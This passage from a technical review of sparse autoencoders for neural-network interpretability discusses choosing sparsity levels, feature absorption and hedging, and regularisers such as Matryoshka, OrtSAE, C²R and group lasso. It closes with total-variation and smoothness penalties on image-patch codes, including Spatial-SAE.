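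An L0 of 18 also led to mixing, but many latents were still correct. With more active latents than concepts, a mixed dictionary can reconstruct activations well by combining several atoms, so minimising reconstruction error only weakly favours the correct atoms. Training still produced the correct dictionary when L0 started high and was lowered to 11, but it left many atoms wrong when L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11. Starting too high therefore seems safer than starting too low.

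JumpReLU SAEs, trained with Anthropic's recipe, settled near the correct L0 of 11 over a wide range of penalty weights.

### Finding the right L0

No one knows the true L0 of a real network, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy computed from the atoms alone, the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of atoms dᵢ and dⱼ. If two atoms for orthogonal concepts both include some of a third concept, they become more similar. For example, the atoms (1, 0, 0.3) and (0, 1, 0.3) have a cosine similarity of 0.08 instead of 0. The average should therefore be lowest when the atoms mix concepts least. In the example with 50 concepts, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11.

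They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The proxy had a clear minimum on Llama but was nearly flat over a wide range of high L0s on layer 5 of Gemma. In both models it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes restricted to a few latents worked best around the same point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

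The agreement with probing is encouraging, but I would not treat 200 as an established optimal L0. *A is for Absorption*, which also used Gemma-2-2B, found the best single latents for first letters in SAEs with an L0 of about 25–50 in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones. The two studies used different SAEs and tests, and *A is for Absorption* cautions against inferring an optimal L0 from its results, but their best L0 values still differ. The proxy also works best if the true directions are nearly orthogonal. If the concepts have similar directions, the correct atoms should too.

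On Gemma, some latents appeared to mix concepts less at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others appeared to mix them more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the same L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. They recommend the proxy mainly for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values, especially when no labelled data are available for probing.

### What it costs to keep concepts apart

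Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analyse these effects together. They describe an SAE by its rate R (the average L0), its distortion D (the average squared error) and a polysemanticity score,

P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − maxⱼ cos²(dᵢ, vⱼ)),

where d₁, …, dₘ are the atoms and the vⱼ are the true concept directions. (R and D have different meanings here from those in the introduction.) An atom along a single concept scores 0, and one halfway between two orthogonal concepts scores 0.5. The hedged atom (1, 0.2) scores 0.04. The dictionary that absorbs "dog" into "poodle" scores 0.25, the average of 0 and 0.5. The dog atom scores 0 although its latent misses every poodle, so Mencattini and colleagues also define a version that adds the same score for the encoder's directions.

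Their most general theorem is that if an SAE's distortion must be at most D₀ and its polysemanticity at most P₀, lowering P₀ can never reduce the lowest achievable rate. Similarly, with a limit on the rate instead of the distortion, lowering P₀ can never reduce the lowest achievable distortion. The proof is that a stricter limit only removes SAEs from consideration, so the best remaining one can't be better than before.

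This holds for any data and any class of SAEs, but it would hold equally for a limit on any other property, such as the length of the longest atom. It also allows the cost of a stricter limit to be zero. To show that monosemantic atoms actually cost something, Mencattini and colleagues need a more specific model. In this toy model, the concepts are orthogonal, each is either absent or present with strength 1, and each reconstruction is a sum of whole concepts. Let c be the vector with a 1 for each concept that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. If the dictionary is monosemantic and the SAE reconstructs only concepts that are present, with no duplicates, then

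D + R = E‖c‖₀.

The right-hand side is the average number of concepts present. The identity holds because, for each concept present, the SAE either reconstructs it, which takes one active latent, or leaves it out, which adds 1 to the squared error.

A mixed atom can make the sum of rate and distortion lower than a monosemantic dictionary can. Suppose 20% of inputs contain a dog that isn't a poodle, 5% contain a poodle, and the rest contain neither. The average number of concepts per input is 0.2 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, the distortion is 0 and the rate is 0.25, so their sum is less than 0.30. A monosemantic dictionary with the same rate has a distortion of 0.05, and one with no distortion needs a rate of 0.30. Mencattini and colleagues call this extra rate a rate tax and prove a general version of the result. Their theorem assumes that no monosemantic SAE within the rate limit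 fits as well as the best polysemantic one. This assumption already implies that a monosemantic SAE needs a higher rate for the same fit, and the theorem adds a lower bound on that rate.

Mencattini and colleagues also work out when mixing concepts lowers the error, using an example with three concepts and two atoms, both of which can be active. Suppose the best monosemantic dictionary leaves out concept A and represents B and C. Replacing the atom for B with one for A and B together lowers the error if A is present in more than half of the inputs that contain B. They therefore argue that whether mixing helps depends on how often concepts occur together, and that correlation is at best a proxy for this.

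That conclusion also depends on their assumption that the SAE has no bias. Suppose A, B and C are independent, and each is present in 60% of inputs. Without a bias, the monosemantic dictionary that leaves A out has an error of 0.60, while the one with the mixed atom has an error of 0.48, so mixing reduces the error even without correlation. With the best bias for each, the monosemantic dictionary has the lower error, 0.24 compared with 0.30. This agrees with the regression in the hedging example, where a bias removes the mixing of independent concepts. Most SAEs have a bias, so correlation may be the better guide to mixing in practice.

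The trade-off seems to extend beyond the exact toy model. Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the concepts can't all be orthogonal, and added a penalty on polysemanticity. Lower polysemanticity again came with a higher rate or distortion. They conclude that reducing polysemanticity without increasing either one requires different training data, not a better architecture or optimiser. This conclusion applies to SAEs that are already optimal, and it leaves open the option of accepting a higher rate or distortion, for instance by using the regularisers in the next section. They also use the theorem to test existing interpretability metrics, as discussed later.

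### Concepts that are usually present

So far, we have assumed that concepts are sparse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that frequently active latents, often called dense latents, were harder to interpret. Researchers have suspected that these latents are artefacts of training.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) argues that many dense latents represent something real. Sun and Stolfo found that dense latents tend to form pairs whose atoms point in opposite directions. This makes sense for a property that can be positive or negative, because latents can't be negative, so each sign needs its own. They also removed the subspace that these atoms span from the activations and trained new SAEs on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAEs should have developed them again, but removing the subspace suppressed them. This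 is good evidence that the dense latents come from the network's activations.

Sun and Stolfo identified dense latents that track a token's position, its part of speech or the context it belongs to. Others affect how uncertain the network's prediction is, or promote words that start with a particular letter. One group mainly reconstructs a principal component, which may reflect where the activations vary most rather than a concept a person could name. The types change with depth, from structural in early layers to semantic in the middle and output-related in the last layers.

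A sparsity penalty falls most heavily on dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. A feature that is active on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to the average L0, as much as 500 features that are each active on 0.1% of tokens. Including a strong dense feature can still lower the total loss, because leaving it out would cause an error on half of all tokens. But a dense feature also occurs alongside many specific concepts, and absorption can happen with each of them. Dense features also raise the number of latents that a correct code needs. Forty features that are each active on half of all tokens would add 20 to the true L0, so an L0 target chosen only to make the codes look sparse could easily be too low.

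## Regularisers that keep concepts apart

To prevent absorption and hedging, researchers have changed the loss or the training text so that mixing concepts increases the loss overall. Group penalties address a different failure, in which an SAE splits one concept across many atoms because representing it takes more than one dimension.

### Nested reconstruction

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, reconstructs each activation several times from larger and larger parts of one dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose sizes m₁ < m₂ < … up to the full dictionary and minimise

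Σₘ ‖x − b − z₁:ₘD₁:ₘ‖²,

where z₁:ₘ contains the first m latents, D₁:ₘ contains their atoms, and b is a bias. The first latents contribute to every reconstruction in the sum. In the smallest one, no later latent can make up for an early latent that fails to fire.

Suppose again that 20% of inputs contain a dog that isn't a poodle, with activation (1, 0), and 5% contain a poodle, with activation (1, 1). The SAE has two latents, and the first must also reconstruct the activation on its own.

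| Dictionary | Error with the first latent | Error with both | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One atom per concept | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Absorption (dog latent misses poodles) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Dog atom changed to (1, 0.11) | 0.042 | 0.002 | 0.044 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the error with both latents, so absorption adds no error and leaves one fewer latent active on every poodle. In the nested loss, absorption doubles the total error. But the last of the three dictionaries, which shows hedging, has the lowest total. Its dog atom contains a little of the poodle direction, which reduces the error of the first reconstruction more than it increases the error of the second.

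In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues make the same point about trained SAEs. The early levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, so they hedge. Giving the smaller reconstructions less weight reduces hedging but also weakens the penalty for absorption. With a weight of 0.5 on the first reconstruction, the best dog atom in the example is (1, 0.08), and the loss penalty for absorption falls from 0.05 to 0.025. On Gemma-2-2B, a compounding multiplier of about 0.75 outperformed both equal weights and an ordinary SAE on targeted probe perturbation, feature splitting and sparse probing.

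Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic concepts arranged in a tree. An ordinary SAE absorbed the general concepts, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered them with only small errors, helped by a sparsity penalty that adapted to reach the true average L0. They then looked at a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the one for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for names such as "Lily", and its general latent for female words still fired on them.

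The main experiment trained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. Matryoshka SAEs also did better than six other designs on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Most of their scores improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often fell.

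The fit was only slightly worse. Explained variance dropped from 72% to 70%, and the network's loss was about the same as with BatchTopK at higher L0s. Using five nested reconstructions made training about 50% slower. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also objects that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Penalties on the angles between atoms

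When "poodle" absorbs "dog", the poodle atom moves towards the dog atom. The same happens when an SAE merges two independent concepts, such as "red" and "square", into an atom for red squares, which is known as feature composition. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, therefore penalise similar atoms directly, by adding

γ · (1/c) Σᵢ (maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²

to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE, where j runs over all atoms except i. In the poodle example, the two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.71 after absorption and 0 before it. With γ = 0.25, the value they used, absorption adds 0.125 to the loss.

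Comparing all pairs of 65,536 atoms at every step would be too slow, so Korznikov and colleagues randomly divide the atoms into eight groups at each step and compare only atoms in the same group. Two similar atoms are therefore compared on about one step in eight, which is still enough to separate them over a long training run. Computing the penalty only every fifth step, with five times the weight, worked about as well.

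These are their results on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 70:

| | Explained variance | Similarity to nearest atom | Absorption rate | Spurious correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.371 | 0.144 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.322 |

OrtSAE loses less fit than the Matryoshka SAE but removes less absorption, and the same was true on Llama-3-8B. OrtSAE's atoms are also less similar to one another than the Matryoshka SAE's, so similarity between atoms can't fully explain absorption. For example, the latent for the word "short" absorbed the letter S although its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that letter's direction. The penalty uses the square of this similarity, which is only 0.014, so it hardly discourages this kind of absorption.

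Korznikov and colleagues also report that OrtSAE finds new features. About 9% of its atoms had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every BatchTopK atom, while only 1.5% of BatchTopK atoms were that dissimilar to every OrtSAE atom. This is weak evidence of new concepts, because a random direction would typically also count as new. Its similarity to the nearest of 65,536 random atoms in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically be only about 0.1.

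The penalty makes less sense if the network's directions for two concepts are not perpendicular. Suppose two concepts lie 60 degrees apart, each input contains exactly one of them at strength 1, and only one latent may be active. The correct dictionary has no reconstruction error but a penalty of 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625. The total is lowest, at about 0.034, when the atoms are 75 degrees apart, so neither matches its concept. In this example, any positive γ moves the atoms at least slightly away from the concepts. Related concepts such as the days of the week, which share neurons in GPT-2, seem likely to have this problem.

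*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared dot products of all pairs, so atoms pointing in opposite directions are penalised as much as identical ones. OrtSAE's formula instead uses the largest signed similarity, so it does not penalise opposite pairs. OrtSAE's approach seems preferable because Sun and Stolfo found opposite pairs among the dense latents.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead pushes the encoder direction of each general latent to be perpendicular to the atoms of the other general latents, so the atoms themselves can be as similar as the concepts are. The paper reports far fewer dead latents with this term. The term would not prevent absorption in the poodle example, however, because the dog latent's encoder direction there, (1, −1), is already perpendicular to the absorbed poodle atom, (0.71, 0.71).

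*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder and does not constrain the angles between dictionary atoms. It uses matching pursuit, which picks the atom that best fits the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution and repeats on the remainder. Each remainder is perpendicular to the atom just subtracted, so the encoder picks a second atom only to fit what the first left unexplained.

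### Consistency across inputs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, blame absorption on sparsity terms that treat each input separately. A poodle's code is cheaper with one active latent than with two, whatever the SAE does with other dogs. Their method, C²R, adds a term computed over a whole batch,

(1/c) Σᵢ ρᵢ² (nᵢ + nⱼ).

Here dⱼ is the atom most similar to dᵢ, and ρᵢ is their cosine similarity, or zero if the similarity is negative. The length nᵢ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared values over the batch.

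In a batch of 100 inputs that includes 5 poodles and 20 other dogs, the L1 norms of the codes add up to 30 with one atom per concept. Absorption lowers this to 27.1, so an L1 penalty favours it. Penalising the L2 norm of each atom's activations across the batch favours the correct dictionary instead. These norms add up to √25 + √5 = 7.24 for the correct dictionary and √20 + √10 = 7.63 with absorption.

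Partial absorption is a different matter. If the poodle latent takes over a share α of the dog concept, the sum of the lengths is smallest at α = 1/3, where it is 7.07. Jin and colleagues derive the general condition. The sum rises with α only if

α ≥ 1 / (√(A/B) + 1),

where A is the total squared strength of the general concept on inputs without the specific one, and B is the total squared strength of the specific concept. They found that 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs met this condition and present it as a theoretical guarantee. But it only means that the lengths push α down towards the threshold. With the median A/B of 82, the threshold is about 0.1, so some absorption would remain. The factor ρᵢ² has to remove the rest, since it is zero only when the atoms are perpendicular or point away from each other. This makes C²R closer to OrtSAE than its motivation suggests.

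Jin and colleagues trained each design five times on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and k = 100. Zeroing the activation changes the network's output, and this change is measured by KL divergence. The KL score is the fraction of that change avoided by using the reconstruction instead of zeros.

| | KL score | Explanation score | Similarity to nearest atom | Absorption rate (95% interval) |
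|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.9621 | 0.931 | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 0.931 | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 0.930 | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 |
| C²R | 0.9628 | 0.931 | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 |

The Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate in this test is about half C²R's, although C²R is described as the best. C²R's interval also overlaps with OrtSAE's. C²R's advantage is that it reduces absorption by two thirds with no measurable loss of fit, though the Matryoshka SAE's loss is also small, at 0.0024 on the KL score.

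The ablations suggest that the lengths help. Without the factor ρᵢ², absorption was still low, at 0.052, but the KL score fell to 0.844 because the term also penalised unrelated latents. Adding C²R to OrtSAE lowered absorption from 0.061 to 0.052 in a single run, a difference well within the variation between runs. C²R had fewer dead latents than OrtSAE (0.9% against 4.6%). Jin and colleagues plausibly attribute this to their penalty growing with a latent's activity, so that it puts little pressure on latents that are still developing. They also warn that C²R may suppress distinct concepts whose directions happen to be similar.

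### Masking tokens

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, randomly mask tokens in the text without changing the loss. Each token has a 0.3 probability of being replaced with "..." before the language model processes the text, and the SAE trains on the resulting activations. Masking changes the context of the remaining tokens, which should weaken accidental associations between concepts that often appear together.

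Masking tokens can't separate concepts that belong to the same token. Masking "short" removes both the word and its first letter, and every "short" that remains still starts with S. So it is unclear why masking should reduce first-letter absorption, which the study measured.

Masking gave mixed results. All the SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents, despite the abstract's claim of improvements across architectures. At an L0 of 20, masking raised the absorption score, where higher is better, from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma-2-2B. At L0s of 80 and 160, it made Gemma's score slightly worse. Gemma's probing score rose by four points at an L0 of 40 but fell slightly at the other three L0s. Explained variance changed by about one point or less. The tables give single values without intervals, so some of these differences may be noise.

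Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained probes on the latents and tested them on eight datasets whose distributions differed from that of the training data. Masking improved the average result by 1.5% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma, but probes on the raw activations still did better. Varying the context more during training could plausibly help on such data, whether or not it affects absorption.

### Concepts that fill several dimensions

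Pulling atoms apart does not help with a concept such as the orientation of a curve, which varies continuously around a circle. An ordinary SAE covers the circle with many atoms, each for a narrow range of angles. A group penalty lets several atoms act as one unit. Divide the latents into blocks and let z_g be the part of the code in block g. The group lasso norm is

‖z‖₂,₁ = Σ_g ‖z_g‖₂,

the sum of the blocks' lengths. With blocks of one latent, it is the L1 norm.

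To see how it switches whole blocks on and off, suppose the atoms are perpendicular and a block's true values are a_g. Minimising ‖a_g − z_g‖² + λ‖z_g‖₂ gives

z_g = max(1 − λ / (2‖a_g‖₂), 0) · a_g.

This is soft thresholding applied to the block's length. With λ = 0.5, true values of (0.2, 0.1) have a length of 0.22, below the threshold of 0.25, so both become zero. Values of (0.3, 0.2) have a length of 0.36 and become (0.09, 0.06), while an L1 penalty would give (0.05, 0). The group lasso keeps the ratio between the two values, which represents the position within the concept, but it shrinks both values.

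*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tests three designs on vision models. The first uses the group lasso. The second keeps the k blocks with the largest norms, just as TopK keeps the k largest latents. The third does the same but requires the atoms in each block to be perpendicular to one another, and uses the same atoms for encoding and decoding. All three allow negative latents, because non-negative ones would cover only part of each block's subspace.

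They first built synthetic activations by adding up points from a few known shapes, such as circles, spheres and tori. Single blocks explained 93–97% of the variance of the shapes they matched, compared with 53% for the atoms of a TopK SAE. The mixture of factor analysers described earlier explained 38%, because it assigns each activation to one region and can't add several together. These data have exactly the structure that block sparsity assumes, so the test shows that the method works when its assumption holds.

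Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe real activations from the vision model DINOv3 to a given accuracy. Some of those bits specify which units are active. Choosing 10 of 1,000 blocks takes 78 bits, while choosing 30 of 3,000 separate atoms takes 239. But larger blocks need more bits for their values. The total was lowest with two to four latents per block, and lower than for single atoms at every setting tested. When blocks were allowed 16 latents, the average block still used only about three dimensions.

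In the image classifier InceptionV1, one block covered curves of every orientation, whereas individual neurons and SAE latents each covered a narrow range. In DINOv3, another block tracked the amount of sunlight in rendered scenes of twelve different objects. Blocks also detected ImageNet classes with a higher F1 than single latents did. The study includes no human ratings. A block is harder to interpret than a single direction because rotating the atoms inside it changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so a researcher must first find the main axes of variation within it. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks are the wrong structure for language and video.

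Blocks belong to an older family of penalties called structured sparsity, in which groups can also overlap. A tree-shaped norm puts each latent in a group with all its descendants, so a specific latent can be active only if its general one is. With the groups {dog, poodle} and {poodle}, the penalty is √2 + 1 = 2.41 for a poodle's correct code, (1, 1), and 2√2 = 2.83 for the absorbed code, (0, √2). The tree norm therefore reverses the L1 ranking that causes absorption, but someone has to specify the tree in advance. A Matryoshka SAE needs only an order, from early latents to late ones. Topographic norms arrange the latents on a grid and use overlapping neighbourhoods as groups, which makes neighbouring latents more likely to be active together and tends to place similar atoms side by side. None of these norms links the codes of neighbouring image patches or tokens.

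### Which gains are independent of the design

Some of the improvements follow almost directly from the penalties. C²R and OrtSAE both penalise similarity between atoms, so their atoms are naturally less similar, yet Jin and colleagues report this similarity as a measure of feature composition. Korznikov and colleagues used a second test, in which another SAE tries to reconstruct the atoms from a smaller set of directions. OrtSAE's atoms were harder to reconstruct, but random directions would be too.

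The absorption rate is better evidence, because none of these methods uses first letters in training. It could still overstate the improvement, because the metric misses absorption that several latents share. Pushing atoms apart might spread a letter's direction across several latents without repairing the general one, though nobody seems to have checked.

Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation measure properties less closely related to what the terms penalise. Jin and colleagues reported scores on these two tests of 0.117 and 0.037 for the Matryoshka SAE, 0.105 and 0.023 for C²R, 0.086 and 0.006 for OrtSAE, and 0.035 and 0.005 for BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues also found that the Matryoshka SAE did best on both. Because both teams reported that a rival method beat their own, this is the most convincing evidence for any of these terms. Neither team's comparison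 included hedging, on which the Matryoshka SAE would probably do worse.

All four designs in Jin and colleagues' test had explanation scores of about 0.93, even though their absorption rates differed by a factor of five, so these scores are of little use for detecting absorption.

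## Total variation and smoothness between image patches

The terms described so far penalise single codes, similar atoms or a latent's activity over a batch, and don't depend on where in an image an activation comes from. But objects and textures usually cover several neighbouring patches. A smoothness penalty increases the loss when a latent's value differs between neighbouring patches. Total variation is the best-known penalty of this kind in image processing, but the main experiment on a vision model's activations uses squared differences.

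### Why standard objectives ignore the layout

As the introduction noted, shuffling the patches of an image together with their codes does not change the value of the usual objective. This follows from its form:

Σᵢ (‖xᵢ − zᵢD‖² + λR(zᵢ)).

Each term involves a single patch, and reordering the terms doesn't change their sum. The matching prior treats the codes of different patches as independent, so under it, a grass latent being active in one patch doesn't change the probability that it is active in the next. BatchTopK links the patches in a batch through a shared limit on the number of active latents, but this limit doesn't depend on which patches are neighbours. Training often discards the layout anyway. For example, *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains on randomly sampled patches.

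Mencattini and colleagues, who developed Spatial-SAE, show that patch activations in the vision model DINOv2 are not independent. A patch's true neighbours explain more of its activation than an equal number of random patches from the same image. Using the same image is a good control, because any two patches of one photograph have something in common. Nearby patches are also more similar than distant ones at every depth of the network.

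Patch codes can still be correlated under an independent prior. Neighbours with similar activations usually get similar codes from any encoder, and each activation already contains some context from the rest of the image. The prior matters most when two codes fit a patch's activation almost equally well.

### What total variation measures

For a latent with values z₁, …, zₙ at positions along a line, the total variation is

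TV(z) = Σᵢ |zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ|.

The two latents below are active equally often and equally strongly, so neither L0 nor L1 can tell them apart.

| Values at six positions | L0 | L1 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The first latent switches on once and off once. The second changes at every step.

On a grid, one common version adds the differences in both directions,

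TV(z) = Σ ( |z_{p+1,q} − z_{p,q}| + |z_{p,q+1} − z_{p,q}| ),

where p and q are the row and column. Another, called isotropic, takes the square root of the sum of the two squared differences at each position. If a latent drops by 1 in both directions, the first version adds 2 and the isotropic version adds 1.41, so the first makes diagonal edges relatively expensive.

If a latent is either 0 or 1, the first version counts the borders between active and inactive patches. Suppose a staircase fills a block of 5 × 8 patches in the middle of an image. The table shows three ways to cover it with one active latent per patch, so L0 and L1 are 40 in every case.

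| Code for the staircase | Total variation, summed over latents |
|---|---|
| One latent covers the whole block | 26 |
| Two latents cover one half each | 18 + 18 = 36 |
| Two latents alternate like the squares of a chessboard | 80 + 80 = 160 |

Total variation therefore penalises splitting a region between latents, and a hole inside the block would add another 4. But it doesn't reward coverage itself. A latent that covers only a 2 × 5 corner of the staircase has a total variation of 14, and one that never fires has a total variation of 0. The reconstruction error has to penalise leaving the rest of the staircase uncovered.

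The penalty can also change which atom is selected when two reconstruct a patch almost equally well. Suppose an atom for foliage reconstructs a patch with a squared error of 0.09 and an atom for grass with an error of 0.10, while grass is active at strength 1 in all four neighbours. Under the usual objective, foliage is selected. A total variation penalty of weight μ adds 2μ for each neighbour if the patch is foliage, because both latents then differ by 1, and nothing if it is grass. Grass therefore gives the lower objective once 8μ exceeds 0.01. This helps if the patch shows grass, but grass would also be selected if the patch showed the tip of a branch.

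### Sharp and gradual changes

Squared differences are the main alternative to total variation. If a latent rises from 0 to 1 in a single jump, both penalties equal 1. If it rises in four steps of 0.25, the total variation is still 4 × 0.25 = 1, but the squared penalty falls to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Total variation therefore penalises both rises equally, while squared differences penalise the gradual rise less and so blur edges.

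To see the effect on a code, suppose that the true values are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and that we minimise the squared error plus 0.6 times each penalty:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Squared differences | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Total variation keeps the edge in one place but reduces its height. It is an L1 penalty on differences, so it also causes shrinkage, which is largest for small objects. For a run of w active positions with a long stretch of zeros on either side, and a penalty weight of μ, lowering the run by h adds wh² to the error and reduces the penalty by 2μh, so the best reduction is h = μ/w. With μ = 0.6, a run of ten positions is lowered by 0.06 and a single position by 0.6. This is a reason to keep μ low when looking for small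 objects.

### Where the penalty applies

Researchers use total variation in three places, but it directly shapes the features only when applied to the map of each latent, as in the examples above. The penalty then depends on the choice of atoms, and it is lower for a dictionary that covers a region with one atom than for one that needs several.

The penalty can also apply to the reconstruction. Altuntaç (2026), in *Learned Dictionaries with Total Variation and Non-Negativity for Single-Cell Microscopy*, minimises

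½‖x − x̂‖² + λ TV(x̂)

for microscope images x of single cells, where no pixel of the reconstruction x̂ may be negative. The atoms are perpendicular and have unit length, and the total variation replaces an L1 penalty on the codes from earlier work. This objective depends on the atoms and codes only through x̂, so, like squared error alone, it cannot identify individual atoms. Altuntaç notes that the learned atoms span the leading principal components of the denoised images, which means that the method amounts to a form of PCA.

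In an SAE, penalising differences between neighbouring reconstructions would also do little to reduce fragmentation. When neighbouring patches use different but similar atoms, their reconstructions barely differ, so the penalty is small. A penalty on differences between the codes, by contrast, would be as large as if the atoms were dissimilar.

In the third use, the network and its features are already fixed. Researchers optimise a synthetic image to activate a neuron or latent as strongly as possible, subtracting a penalty from the objective to keep the image recognisable. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) used total variation as this penalty. It found that strong smoothing, such as from a high weight on this term, produces a single, centred but blurry object, which served as a starting point to be sharpened from the centre outwards. A single, coherent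 object in such an image may therefore come partly from the penalty.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied the technique to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*. They compared several penalty weights by eye on 30 raw channels and 30 SAE latents, and chose a total variation weight of 0.5 for the channels and 0 for the latents. They described SAE latents as "hypersensitive to smoothing", but had no numerical measure of interpretability. This result concerns visualising trained features, so it isn't evidence against smoothness during SAE training.

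### Experience from imaging

Total variation penalties on the maps themselves come from imaging. *Joint Reconstruction and Low-Rank Decomposition for Dynamic Inverse Problems* (Arridge, Fernsel and Hauptmann, 2020) lists total variation among the typical penalties for NMF. The paper studies sequences of X-ray images, arranged in a matrix with one row per pixel and one column per time step. NMF writes this matrix as a product BC, where each column of B is a spatial map and each row of C gives that map's brightness over time. The maps correspond to the latents in this report and the rows of C to the atoms, so a total variation penalty on B is the same kind of term as one on an SAE's latent maps. Separate penalties on B and C can make the maps smooth in space without affecting how quickly their brightness changes.

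Arridge and colleagues wanted to include total variation in the objective of their baseline method, but found it too computationally demanding with so many time steps. They instead applied the penalty afterwards by denoising the finished reconstruction, then ran PCA or NMF on it.

Brain imaging is a closer precedent because it combines total variation with a learned dictionary. In functional MRI, each small volume of the brain has a signal that varies over time, and researchers look for regions that share a signal. *Machine learning in resting-state fMRI analysis* (2018), a review, describes a method that adds total variation to dictionary learning across several subjects. *Region segmentation for sparse decompositions* (2014) cites a 2013 method of this kind, by Abraham and colleagues, for extracting brain regions. Smoothness makes anatomical sense here because a functional region usually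 occupies connected tissue. A functional network can consist of several distant regions, and total variation allows this because it penalises the borders of each region but not the distance between them.

*PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to discover the parts of objects, using a pre-trained DINOv2 network. Earlier methods assumed that each part is small and compact. Replacing this assumption with a total variation penalty, which allows a part to have several connected pieces of any size, substantially improved both part discovery and classification. This supports the idea that total variation suits the activations of such networks. However, the method was trained with class labels to find parts that help classify an image, and it does not learn a dictionary that reconstructs the activations.

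No published study appears to have tested total variation on the latent maps of an SAE, or of any other sparse dictionary trained to reconstruct a network's activations, so it is unknown whether total variation would give better features than squared differences.

### Smooth and local codes in Spatial-SAE

Spatial-SAE (October 2026) is the most direct test of a smoothness penalty on an SAE for images. It writes each patch's code as a sum, zᵢ = sᵢ + rᵢ, where the smooth code sᵢ describes what the patch shares with its neighbours and the local code rᵢ describes what is specific to that patch. If a thin pole stands in front of a wall, the smooth code should represent the wall and the local code should represent the pole.

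Its objective is

½‖X − (S + R)D‖² + λ_S‖S‖₁ + λ_R‖R‖₁ + (μ/2) [ Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ‖R‖² − Σ wᵢⱼ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² ],

where S and R contain the smooth and local codes of one image and both sums run over pairs of neighbours. The first sum penalises differences between smooth codes. The second has a minus sign, so it rewards differences between local codes. On its own, that reward would grow without limit as the local codes grew. The term κ‖R‖² prevents this, because κ is the largest value that the second sum can reach when the squares in R add up to 1.

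In the experiments on real images, patches count as neighbours if they are at most two steps apart, which gives most patches 12 neighbours and makes κ about 16. For a latent of strength 1, the expression in square brackets then contains these costs:

| | In the smooth code | In the local code |
|---|---|---|
| Each patch deep inside a large uniform region | 0 | About 16 |
| A single isolated patch | 12 | About 4 |

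Large regions therefore incur a lower penalty in the smooth code, and isolated details incur a lower one in the local code. But the training loss divides each penalty by the number of atoms in that code, so with TopK, isolated details also incur a lower penalty in the smooth code. With the 2,688 smooth and 384 local atoms chosen for the TopK design, the penalty for an isolated patch is about 0.004 in the smooth code and 0.01 in the local one.

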